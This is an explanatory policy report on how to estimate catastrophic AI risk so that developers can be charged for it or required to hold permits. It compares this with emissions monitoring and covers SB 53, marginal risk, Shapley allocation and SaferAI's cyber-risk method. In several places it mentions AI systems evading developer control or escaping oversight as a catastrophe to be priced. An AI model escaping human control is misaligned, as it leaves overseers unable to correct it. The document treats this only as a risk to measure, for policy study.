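# Estimating and verifying catastrophic AI risk as the basis for charges and permits

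## Why a charge on AI risk needs an estimate where a carbon charge has a meter

A risk charge is a payment that an AI developer would owe in proportion to the catastrophic harm expected from its model. A risk permit allows its holder to create a stated amount of catastrophic risk, and is used up as the holder does so. Both ideas come from pollution policy, where governments have long taxed or capped emissions. The catastrophes include people losing control of advanced AI systems, or someone using AI to build a biological weapon that kills a large part of a population.

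No AI catastrophe has happened, so it is hard to set the amount a developer owes. A power company can measure its sulphur emissions with a monitor in the chimney, but no instrument measures how much catastrophic risk an AI developer's model created last year. Somebody has to estimate a probability, and the charge can be only as accurate as that estimate.

A charge on AI risk requires an estimate of expected harm, which is the probability of each event in a stated period multiplied by the size of its loss, summed over all events. Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and no other way of causing a catastrophe. Its expected harm is 1/10,000 × $1 trillion, or $100 million a year. If the government charges for that harm in full, the developer owes $100 million for each year the model is in use.

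### Charges and permits

The argument for such payments goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who wrote in 1920 about costs that an activity imposes on people outside it. Factory smoke was one of his examples. The factory owner does not pay for the neighbours' dirty air, so the price of the goods is too low and the factory makes too much of them. A corrective, or Pigouvian, charge makes the owner pay that outside cost. The survey *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) explains that a firm may then cut back the activity, switch to something less harmful, or raise its prices, in which case customers buy less. The amount owed is a rate multiplied by a charge base, which is the quantity being charged. For a carbon tax, the base is tons of carbon dioxide.

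Under a cap with permits, the government decides how much pollution it will allow in total, divides that total into allowances and lets companies trade them. A company that can clean up cheaply does so and sells its spare allowances to one that cannot. Trading sets the price, whereas under a charge the government sets the price and the companies' choices determine the quantity.

### How regulators measure emissions

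Congress created the US sulphur dioxide programme, the country's first national cap-and-trade scheme, in 1990 to reduce acid rain. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs it. According to the overview in EPA's *Acid Rain Program*, the final cap is 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what the power sector emitted in 1980. Each allowance covers one ton, and at the end of each year every plant must hold enough allowances to cover its emissions.

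The trade depends on knowing those tons. EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025) explains that without accurate figures for each unit's actual emissions, allowances will not have a consistent value and nobody can be sure that the promised reductions took place. Generating units must therefore measure and record their sulphur dioxide emissions continuously, and most do so with monitors in the stack. The plants test the monitors so that a ton at one site equals a ton at another, and EPA audits the data. More than 99% of the hourly figures are quality-assured measurements, and calculated values fill the gaps.

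Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, a plant whose monitor has been available between 80% and 90% of the time must fill a missing hour of data with the highest hourly concentration from the previous 720 quality-assured hours. Below 80%, it must enter the maximum concentration the unit could produce. An owner who neglects the monitor will therefore usually have to report more sulphur than the plant emitted, and buy allowances for it.

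A formula also sets the penalty for exceeding one's allowances. It is $2,000 a ton multiplied by an inflation factor, which comes to $5,053 for 2025 and $5,200 for 2026, according to an EPA notice in the Federal Register (2025). A plant that overshot by 1,000 tons in 2025 must pay $5.053 million without waiting for a demand, and must make up the excess with extra reductions the following year. EPA's *Building Flexibility with Accountability into Clean Air Programs* credits much of the programme's success to these provisions and to the monitoring. Plants in the programme emitted 936,000 tons in 2021, 94% less than in 1990, according to EPA's *2021 Power Sector Programs* (2023), which adds that other trends in the power industry helped.

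Most plant operators in the European Union's carbon market calculate their carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel they burn and its carbon content, rather than measuring them in the stack. Each operator draws up a monitoring plan, which a national authority must approve, and an accredited independent verifier checks the yearly report. A carbon charge can therefore work without a meter, provided that the inputs to the calculation are measurable and an outsider can repeat it. A risk estimate is also a calculation, and some of its inputs, such as a model's scores on tests of dangerous knowledge, are measurable. But chemistry fixes how much carbon dioxide a ton of a given coal produces, and there is no comparable factor for converting test scores into a yearly probability of catastrophe.

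### What catastrophic AI risk lacks

The chance that a model contributes to a catastrophe cannot be measured like a ton of sulphur dioxide, which weighs the same whoever weighs it. It depends on who can use the model, what those people want, how well the safeguards hold and what defences the rest of society has. Two careful people with the same evidence can reach different figures without either making a mistake. Faivre and Cen, who compare the measurement problems of eight kinds of AI harm, describe capability, probability and expected harm in the catastrophic case as "inherently speculative".

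Catastrophic AI risk also lacks the repeated observations available for carbon emissions. A stack monitor takes hourly readings, up to 8,760 a year, so one faulty reading hardly matters and drift shows up against the rest. Evaluators can run the same test on a model hundreds of times to get a firm figure for what it can do, but those tests don't provide a series of catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

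Emissions reports can also be checked later. If power plants had under-reported their sulphur on a large scale, scientists would have found the missing sulphur in the rain, where sulphate deposits have in fact decreased. A risk estimate can't be checked this way within a useful time. Suppose that a developer puts its model's yearly risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The probability of a year without a catastrophe is 99.99% on the developer's estimate and 99.9% on the true one, so the regulator learns almost nothing from such a year. Even if a hundred such models ran for ten years, the chance of no catastrophe would be about 90% on the developers' estimate and 37% on the true one, so the tenfold error would go unnoticed for the whole decade more than a third of the time.

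A carbon charge also needs an estimate, because somebody must decide how much damage a ton of emissions does, and economists disagree widely about that. But that estimate sets the rate, which is public and the same for every payer, while the base is measured. With a charge on AI risk, the base itself is an estimate. Each developer has its own figure, knows more about it than anyone else does, and pays less if the figure is lower.

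### Why ask for payment before the harm

Making the developer pay after a model causes a disaster would be simpler, because courts could count the damage and nobody would need to forecast it, but the objection is that the developer could not pay. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, calls this AI's judgment-proof problem. A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages for which it is liable. His yardsticks are Hurricane Katrina, at an estimated $125 billion, and the coronavirus pandemic, whose cost to the United States one estimate puts at $16 trillion. Victims of a loss on that scale would go largely uncompensated. Even before a disaster, a firm has no financial reason to guard against harm beyond the value of what it owns, because it can lose no more than that.

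Suppose the developer of the invented model is worth $100 billion, which is the most it can lose under liability. Its expected loss is then 1/10,000 × $100 billion, or $10 million a year, while the expected harm is $100 million a year. Liability alone therefore gives it only a tenth of the full incentive to be careful. A yearly charge of $100 million would restore the full incentive, and the company could pay it.

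Friedman wants the other AI firms to cover whatever damages the responsible firm cannot pay, each in proportion to its riskiness, so that they have a reason to watch one another. He does not propose payment in advance, but the scheme still needs a risk figure for every firm to work out what each owes. He suggests a formula using inputs such as computing power, number of parameters and revenue. Shared liability thus relies on a cruder estimate, and it raises the limit on what victims can recover but does not remove it.

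A developer with unlimited funds might still take too little care, because it may sincerely believe its model is safe. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study this using an economic model with one developer and two periods. The developer can release its system to some users first, learn from what happens, and then release it to everyone or withdraw it. If the developer and society agree about the risk, a tax equal to the damage actually done leads the developer to the socially best choices. If the developer is more optimistic than society, it expects a smaller tax bill and releases systems that society would hold back. A developer that put the invented model's risk at 1 in 100,000 would count full liability as a cost of $10 million a year, however much money it had.

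A tax in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate, removes most of this distortion. Some remains in the economists' model because the ideal tax also corrects for how far the developer's beliefs differ from society's, and the regulator cannot observe the developer's beliefs. If it asked, developers would feign pessimism, since the correction is smaller for pessimists. Where the charge is based on the risk a developer declares, developers would instead be tempted to declare too little risk. Guerreiro and his co-authors conclude that compulsory testing followed by approval or withdrawal does better than the usual kind of tax.

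That is a serious argument against pricing, but it rests on assumptions that fit catastrophes poorly. In the model, a system can be withdrawn after the first period with no further harm, but a regulator cannot count on that if the harm is a pandemic or a loss of control. The tax also fails only in deciding how widely to test. It does as well as direct regulation in the final decision to release, because it takes nothing from a beneficial system and all the revenue from a harmful one. In either case, the regulator needs its own estimate of the harm.

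Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, mention another way to collect money early. A developer would pay a deposit and get it back with interest after a set period if its model had caused no safety issues. For catastrophes alone, this amounts to liability with the money set aside, although it appears to avoid the estimate. The developer of the invented model would expect to lose 1/10,000 of its deposit each year, so the deposit would have to be $1 trillion for that loss to equal a $100 million charge. A deposit makes more sense for smaller, more frequent incidents.

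### What an understated figure does

Suppose the official estimate for the invented model is ten times too low, at 1 in 100,000. Under a charge, the developer pays $10 million a year instead of $100 million. The lost revenue matters less than the weaker incentive to reduce risk. A developer considering only its own finances will reject any safeguard that costs more than $10 million a year, even one that would have removed the entire $100 million of expected harm. Other developers' charges don't change.

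Under permits, the same mistake also makes room for other developers' models. For example, a cap that allows a total risk of 1 in 1,000 a year could be divided into ten permits of 1 in 10,000 each, enough for ten models like the invented one. A developer whose estimate is ten times too low needs only a tenth of a permit and can sell the rest to cover someone else's model. If every estimate is ten times too low, a hundred models fit under the cap. The permits still add up and no one owes a penalty, but if all hundred are released, the true risk is about 1 in 100 a year, ten times what the government meant to allow. Whether developers would release that many depends on demand, but the cap would no longer prevent it.

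Overestimating the risk also does harm. If an estimate is ten times too high, the developer could face a $1 billion bill that keeps a useful model off the market, or a single model could fill the whole cap under a permit system.

Economists usually choose between a charge and a cap with an argument from Martin Weitzman's 1974 work, summarised by Guerreiro and colleagues, that a cap is better when small errors in the price would cause large, unwanted swings in quantity. Although this seems to favour a cap for a catastrophe, Weitzman's planner can see how much firms produce, even while unsure of their costs. A regulator who cannot observe the quantity of risk does not get the certainty about quantity that makes a cap attractive.

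### Existing charges and proposals

Faivre and Cen record no tax or permit in force for catastrophic AI risk. Their survey deals mainly with the United States and dates from July 2026, so it would not show a measure adopted later that year. The closest thing to an AI tax already enacted is Virginia's tax on the electricity that data centres use.

Most of the proposals concern harms other than catastrophe, or the sharing of gains from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental measures, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax with attention to data centres' energy use. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed a fund to distribute gains from owning AI capital. Economists have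 also discussed taxes on computing power and on tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Bornstein and Bedi designed their permits to reward efficient computing and reduce emissions.

For catastrophic risk, Faivre and Cen suggest a tax on excess or windfall profits. It needs no probability estimate and reaches the firms that gain most from the largest models. They acknowledge that it does not price particular harms at the margin. A developer with a given profit would owe the same whether its model's yearly risk was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, and spending on a safeguard would lower the tax only as any other expense would. Cristian Trout has proposed a fee that is closer to a risk charge. Developers would pay it according to their risk, in return for compulsory government cover against losses too large to insure.

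## What is charged: the risk that one model adds

The hypothetical model charged $100 million a year could cause a catastrophe in only one way, and other companies' models did not affect the charge. Real cases are messier, so the law must specify which disasters count, what period a payment covers, and whether a developer pays for a trained model, for the products built on it or for everything the company does. It must also specify how to divide the harm when several companies' models would help the same attacker.

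### Which harms count

In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires large AI developers to assess and report catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

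The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things. It could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user. Applied to some invented cases, the definition gives these results:

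| Event | Inside the definition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use a model's expert-level help to make a pathogen, which kills 30 people and seriously injures 25 | Yes | Deaths and serious injuries together exceed 50 |
| A model acting without supervision does $1.5 billion of damage in a cyberattack | Yes | Over $1 billion, with no meaningful human oversight |
| A criminal gang directs the same model through the same attack | No | Humans supervised it |
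| Bad medical advice from a model kills 200 users in separate cases | No | There is no single incident, and the conduct is not on the list |
| The terrorists' instructions are also in a public textbook | No | The law excludes information available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model |
| The terrorists could have had the same instructions from a rival's chatbot | Yes | A rival's chatbot runs on a foundation model, so the exclusion does not apply |

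SB 53 uses the boundary to decide what developers must report, so the only question is whether a risk falls inside it. Setting a charge also requires estimating the size of the loss, including a money value for each death, because a disaster that kills 51 people and one that kills 51 million both fall inside the boundary. The boundary is also low for setting a charge. A developer worth $100 billion could pay court-ordered damages for a $2 billion disaster, so if the charge covered such losses too, the developer would pay twice unless the government credited one payment against the other.

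Developers define "catastrophic risk" differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the term for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and the company addresses SB 53's definition in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage and adds a category for harmful manipulation. If each company declared its risk under its own definition, one might be charged for the risk of billion-dollar hacks and another only for the risk that civilisation collapses.

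### The period, the object and the stage

Expected harm needs a stated period. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how other industries choose the unit to suit the hazard. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be at most one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable.

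Flight hours increase with use, whereas a plant-year is the same however much electricity the plant sells. A fleet that flies 10 million hours a year at the aviation limit has about a 1% chance of such a failure each year, and flying twice as much doubles it. For AI, a model-year suits misuse, since a determined attacker needs only one account. Running hours are better for harm from the model's own behaviour, which has more chances to happen the more the model runs. A charge could use the model-year throughout if the estimate for each year reflects how widely the model runs.

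A model's risk changes with how it is used, even though its weights, the numbers it learns in training, stay the same wherever it runs. Charging for the weights alone would be simplest, but it would miss these changes. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed statistical model of AI risk, treats risk as changing with data, computing resources and deployment conditions, so giving a model access to a laboratory's equipment would change the estimate without altering its weights. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) therefore covers whole systems, including tools, interfaces and the software around the model. A workable arrangement is to estimate the risk of each system in use, add the risk of the stored weights, and bill the company for the total. The estimate would have to change during the year if the company removed a safeguard or added a powerful tool.

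A charge that began at public release would miss much of the expected harm. SB 53 covers a model's development, storage, use and deployment, and large developers must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Stored models pose a risk because thieves can copy the weights and remove their safeguards. Suppose the invented model has a 1% yearly chance of theft, and stolen weights would then have a 1% chance of leading to the $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm from theft is 1% × 1% × $1 trillion, or $100 million a year, which equals the expected harm from the model's ordinary service. A developer that never released the model would therefore still owe the half of the charge that covers theft.

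### Total risk, marginal risk and the baseline

People made biological weapons and broke into computers before AI, and a developer should not pay for attacks that would have happened anyway. The total risk is the chance of such an attack from all causes. The marginal risk is that chance minus a baseline, which is the chance in some comparison world without the model. If the yearly chance of a large biological attack is 0.5% without AI and 1.7% with it, AI's marginal risk is 1.2 percentage points.

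*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk, stated as an absolute increase, for dangers that AI makes worse. Doubling a risk of 1 in a million adds 1 in a million, while a 10% rise in a risk of 1 in 100 adds 1 in 1,000, a thousand times as much. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that loss of control has no baseline risk to subtract, because an AI system cannot escape human control in a world without AI.

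The main dispute is over what to compare a new model with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible baselines: human performance, the state of the world at some past date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. One advantage of a fixed date is that the baseline does not change when somebody releases a dangerous model. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices in creating biological and chemical threats with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. For one of its weapons thresholds, Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. Help that a 2023 chatbot could already provide would count against a new model under OpenAI's baseline but not under Anthropic's.

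A baseline that includes the latest models allows risk to creep upwards. Suppose a government accepts any release that adds less than 0.2 points to the existing risk, and ten successive releases add 0.1 each. All ten pass, and together they raise the risk by one point. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that using existing models as the baseline could easily make total risk grow exponentially.

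A baseline without AI is therefore the better one for a charge, though it will become harder to estimate. Researchers can still compare people who use a model with people who have only internet search, but in ten years few people may work without AI. This baseline also gives only the risk that AI adds as a whole, which somebody still has to divide among the models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), for example, subtracts the risk in a world with no significant use of AI from the risk in one where all the attackers in a scenario use it fully.

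### Dividing the risk among several models

Suppose that the 1.2 points come from two models, A and B. Either model alone would add 1 percentage point to the yearly risk. Together they add only 1.2, because most attackers who could get help from one could also get it from the other. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, each point adds $1 billion a year in expected harm, and the pair adds $1.2 billion.

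| Rule | A pays for | B pays for | Points collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays its increment over the other | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Each pays as if it were alone | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Each pays its increment in order of release, A first | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Shapley value | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

If each developer is charged only for the risk its model adds when the other model already exists, the charges cover a third of the harm. The same rule would be worse under a permit system, because developers would need permits for only 0.4 points while creating 1.2 points of real risk. Charging in order of release collects the right total, but the developer that releases first pays five times as much as the second for an identical model.

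The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains of cooperation, averages over the possible orders. A adds 1 point if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its share is (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6. With n models, the share of model i is the sum, over every group S of the other models, of

|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where |S| is the number of models in the group and v is the risk that a group would add by itself. The shares always add up to the risk of all the models together. The price is a great deal of estimation. Two models need three risk figures (A, B and both), but ten models need 1,023, and most of those describe combinations that will never exist. A regulator would have to simplify, for instance by putting models of similar ability in one class and treating them as interchangeable.

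The regulator must also decide whether to divide the risk among models or among companies. For example, one firm might have two interchangeable models and its rival a third, where the three together add 1 point of risk, the same as any one of them alone. The first firm then pays for two-thirds of a point if each model gets an equal share, and for half a point if each company does. Dividing by company is more sensible, since the firm's second model added nothing to the risk.

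Charging Shapley shares can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose models A and B are each worth $500 million a year, all of which goes to their developers. Together they are worth $1 billion and cause $1.2 billion of expected harm, so it would be better to have neither. If each developer paid only for the harm its model adds to the other's, it would pay $200 million, and both would stay. Under the Shapley charge, each would pay $600 million, and both would leave. But if B were worth $2 billion, A would be worth keeping, because it would add $500 million of value and only $200 million of harm. The Shapley charge would still drive it out. When models overlap, the Shapley charge tends to leave too few models and the incremental charge too many. Having too few is the more acceptable error when the harm is catastrophic.

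### The argument that rivals already offer the same thing

If the overlap is complete, A alone adds 1 point, B alone adds 1, and both together also add 1. Each developer can then truthfully claim that withdrawing its model would not change the risk. Under the increment rule neither pays, although the two have created a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe. Under the Shapley value, each pays for half a point.

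Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of the thirteen developers with published safety frameworks referred to rivals' models in this way, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta's critical threshold applied only if a disaster would not occur without "this particular model", a test that neither A nor B would meet. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm the change rigorously, acknowledge publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, judge that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores these documents, marks Google DeepMind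 down for letting comparisons with competitors justify deployment.

Anthropic's 2026 policy puts more conditions on the argument. If the company judges industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on rivals' risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

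The claim that a model's risk completely overlaps with a rival's is often wrong. Williams and colleagues point out that it holds only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. The claim is weakest for loss of control, because each model can escape by itself. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping control, adding a second like it could double the risk.

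Even where the overlap is real, an increment can be a poor measure of responsibility. *marginal risk is bs*, an online post, argues that with three to ten leading developers, each one's contribution should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter replied with a case in which the third of three developers adds 2.88 points to a total of 89%. Those numbers follow if each developer independently has an 80% chance of building a certain system, and the disaster is 90% likely once anyone has built it. The risk is then 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three. The arithmetic is right, but a charge shouldn't use increments, because three developers each charged for 2.88 points would together be charged for less than a tenth of the total risk. Their Shapley shares, which add up to the total, are almost 30 points each.

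Anthropic argues that a company which paused alone might leave the field to less careful rivals and make the world less safe. A charge on all the developers in a country removes most of that problem at home, but not for models from abroad. If B is foreign and pays nothing, charging A for 0.6 points may push its customers to B, and the risk falls by at most 0.2 points. Treating B as part of the background would cut A's charge to 0.2, and to nothing if the overlap were complete, so any foreign release could eliminate a domestic developer's charge. A government could reasonably keep the Shapley share and accept that it will collect only half the total.

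### Hard cases

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back or watch how people use them, so a yearly charge based on deployment doesn't work. The government could instead charge at release for the expected harm in all future years. If the expected harm were $100 million in the first year and fell by a fifth each year as defences improved, the total would be $500 million before discounting later years. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* rejects comparing a new open release with the developer's previous one, because the risk could ratchet up with each release.

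**Fine-tuned derivatives.** Anyone can train open weights further, and Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on how to divide responsibility between the original developer and those who modify the model. The Shapley value can be used to divide the risk, provided the calculation reflects that a derivative cannot exist without its original. Suppose an open model adds 0.5 points of risk, and a version with its safeguards removed raises that to 0.8. The original's share is (0.5 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.65 points, and the modifier's is (0 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.15. The original developer pays for part of the harm that others do with its model, which is reasonable if it could foresee the modification. Collecting the modifier's share may be impossible if the modifier is anonymous.

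**Many agents running one model.** Copies of a model share the same weights, so their risks are not independent. If they were, and each copy had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, a thousand copies would have a chance of about 1 in 1,000, and the charge should rise with the number of copies. But suppose the danger is a hidden flaw that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing, and ten copies are enough to do the damage. Then 10,000 copies are hardly more dangerous than ten, but a per-copy charge would be a thousand times higher.

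**Harm that needs a human attacker.** A model that helps make a weapon causes no harm until somebody decides to use the weapon. Suppose the yearly risk of an attack is 0.2 percentage points without the model and 1.0 with it. If the added 0.8 points were split equally between the developer and the attacker, the developer would pay for only 0.4, and nobody would pay for the rest. The charge should therefore take the existence of attackers as given and make the developer pay for all 0.8 points. SB 53 uses a similar test for weapons, which is whether the model materially contributed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts this with a version of New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, in which harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That test would be useless for a charge, which has to cover improbable attacks, such as one with a yearly chance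 of 1 in 10,000.

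## How a per-model risk estimate is built

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem in the early 1970s. The US government wanted to know how likely a commercial power reactor was to release a large amount of radiation, but none had yet done so. The engineers used probabilistic risk assessment, which divides an accident into smaller failures, estimates the probability of each and combines the probabilities. In a September 2026 paper on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues describe the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees, the method's two main tools.

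An event tree starts with one fault and follows what can happen next. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, the emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 100, and the containment building then leaks 1 time in 10. A large release then happens once in 1,000 × 100 × 10, or one million, reactor-years. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. If the emergency cooling fails whenever its pump or its power supply fails, and the chances of those failures are 0.6% and 0.4%, the fault tree gives about 1%, which is the 1 in 100 used in the event tree.

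Critics disputed the study's probabilities, and in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for some of the findings. But the study had found that minor faults contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks regulators had focused on, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year began with a minor fault. A ranking of dangers can be useful even if the probabilities behind it are poor, but a risk charge has to be calculated from the probabilities themselves.

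Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to keep records and, unlike a human attacker, don't look for ways around the safety system. Jackson and colleagues add that the method assumes engineers can identify in advance how a system might fail, which is a poor assumption for general-purpose AI.

### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, a French non-profit, adapted the method to AI in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out the six steps, and a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies them to cyberattacks. The result is an expected loss in dollars per year, which a risk charge needs as its base.

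The first step is to choose scenarios. Each one names an attacker, a target and a kind of attack, because "cyber risk" as a whole is too vague to estimate. SaferAI's categories allow 560 combinations. The researchers dropped near-duplicates, unrealistic combinations such as hobbyists attacking a power station, and those where AI would make little difference. Any omitted scenario counts as zero in the total.

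The second step divides each scenario into four factors, which multiply to give the expected harm:

attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The probability of success is hard to guess in one go, so SaferAI divides it again into the stages of an attack. The stages come from ATT&CK, a public catalogue run by the American non-profit MITRE, which sorts hackers' methods under 14 aims, such as getting into a network or moving around inside it. An attacker must succeed at every stage s1, s2, …, sn, so

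P(success) = P(s1) × P(s2 | s1) × P(s3 | s1, s2) × … × P(sn | s1, …, sn−1),

where P(s2 | s1) is the probability of completing stage 2 for an attacker who has completed stage 1. The condition makes a large difference. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and would complete both stages of an attack, while the other half would fail at both. Each stage has a 50% success rate, and multiplying the two rates gives 25%. But every attacker who completes stage 1 also completes stage 2, so the true figure is 50% × 100%, or 50%.

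For example, a regulator might want to know how much AI adds to the risk that hackers black out a large region. All the numbers here are invented:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try | 4 | 5 |
| Attempts per group per year | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance of getting into the power company's network | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of then reaching the control systems | 20% | 25% |
| Chance of then causing a blackout | 25% | 30% |
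| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Damage per successful attack | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected harm per year | $200 million | $1.2 billion |

AI adds $1 billion a year of expected harm. None of the regulator's inputs more than doubles, but together the changes multiply the expected harm by six. If several companies' models give the hackers this help, the companies would have to share the $1 billion.

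The third step is to fill in the column of estimates without AI. SaferAI uses crime statistics, incident reports and case studies, and a specialist reviews the figures. As a test, the researchers falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. The data are still poor, because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often don't report attacks. An attack that has never happened has no past rate, so the experts have to guess how many people would try it once AI made it possible.

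The fourth step is to find a measurable property of a model that indicates how much the model would help an attacker. SaferAI uses benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks, because they are cheap to run on every new model. It chose two from more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for a model to detect, exploit or repair. Neither tests whether a model can trick an employee into revealing a password, although some of the scenarios depend on that.

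In the fifth step, experts translate test results into the figures in the AI column. For each factor, they consider about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they might estimate how likely a gang would be to get into the network with a model that could solve that task but nothing harder. In the blackout example, the estimates might rise from 10% for the easiest task to 40% for the hardest, with 20% for the hardest task that the model in question can solve. Once the experts have filled in this scale, a regulator can get a risk estimate specific to a new model by testing it and finding its place on the scale, without asking the experts again. However, models that can solve every task all get the same score, even if some are much better at hacking than others.

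Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a figure for how confident they are that the truth lies between those two values. The group then discusses the answers, and each expert estimates again.

The sixth step combines the experts' ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values together. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible values for the expected harm.

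Using only one expert per draw affects the result. Suppose one expert expects 2 attempts a year with a 0.5% chance of success each, and another expects 8 attempts with a 3% chance. Their forecasts are 0.01 and 0.24 successful attacks a year, an average of 0.125. If the computer also combined each expert's attempts with the other's chances, it would get 0.06 and 0.04 as well, and the average of all four would be 0.0875. At $20 billion per successful attack, the expected harm would fall from $2.5 billion a year to $1.75 billion.

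The averages also differ from the best guesses. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI fits a curve whose average is (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6. If the best guess is $10 billion and the curve runs from $5 billion to $75 billion, the average is (5 + 40 + 75) / 6, or $20 billion. In this example, a charge based on the best guess would cover only half of the expected harm.

### The results for cyberattacks

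SaferAI and outside specialists built nine scenarios. They compared a world without AI to one where attackers have unrestricted use of the best AI of October 2025, and to one where AI can solve every task in the two benchmarks. The table uses the levels that RAND, an American research organisation, assigns to hacking operations, from level 1 for amateurs to level 5 for the most capable states' top-priority operations.

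| Level | Scenario | Expected loss with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and email fraud | Up, the largest rise |
| 2 | Data theft using bought passwords | Up |
| 2 | Stealing passwords to sell | Up |
| 3 | Flooding websites with traffic | Up |
| 3 | Ransomware against small firms | Up |
| 3 | Ransomware against large firms | Down |
| 4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Up |
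| 4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Up |
| 5 | Espionage | Down |

AI increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates were higher still for AI that could solve every benchmark task. Most of these scenarios fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk because they are ordinary crime, in which people direct many attacks that each do limited damage. SaferAI's researchers expect their method to underestimate rare, very large losses and suggest modelling those separately. Their estimates also leave out safeguards in the AI models and any new defences that potential victims adopt.

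SaferAI approached 43 human experts, and nine of them estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. The scenario had ten factors with five benchmark tasks each, so every expert had to provide 50 sets of estimates and then reconsider them in a second round. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers simulated experts by writing descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists and having Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, answer as each of them. One human specialist then looked through the answers for implausible figures.

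In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. These errors multiply, so an estimator who is 55% too low on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage will underestimate the total by a factor of eleven. The human experts estimated a much larger rise in total risk than the simulated ones, in places more than ten times larger. A developer might therefore owe $10 million or more than $100 million, depending on which group made the estimate.

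Neither group is clearly reliable. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline for a factor that AI was supposed to increase, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Experts whose estimates are further from the group's average should also be less certain. The correlation between distance from the average and uncertainty averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts.

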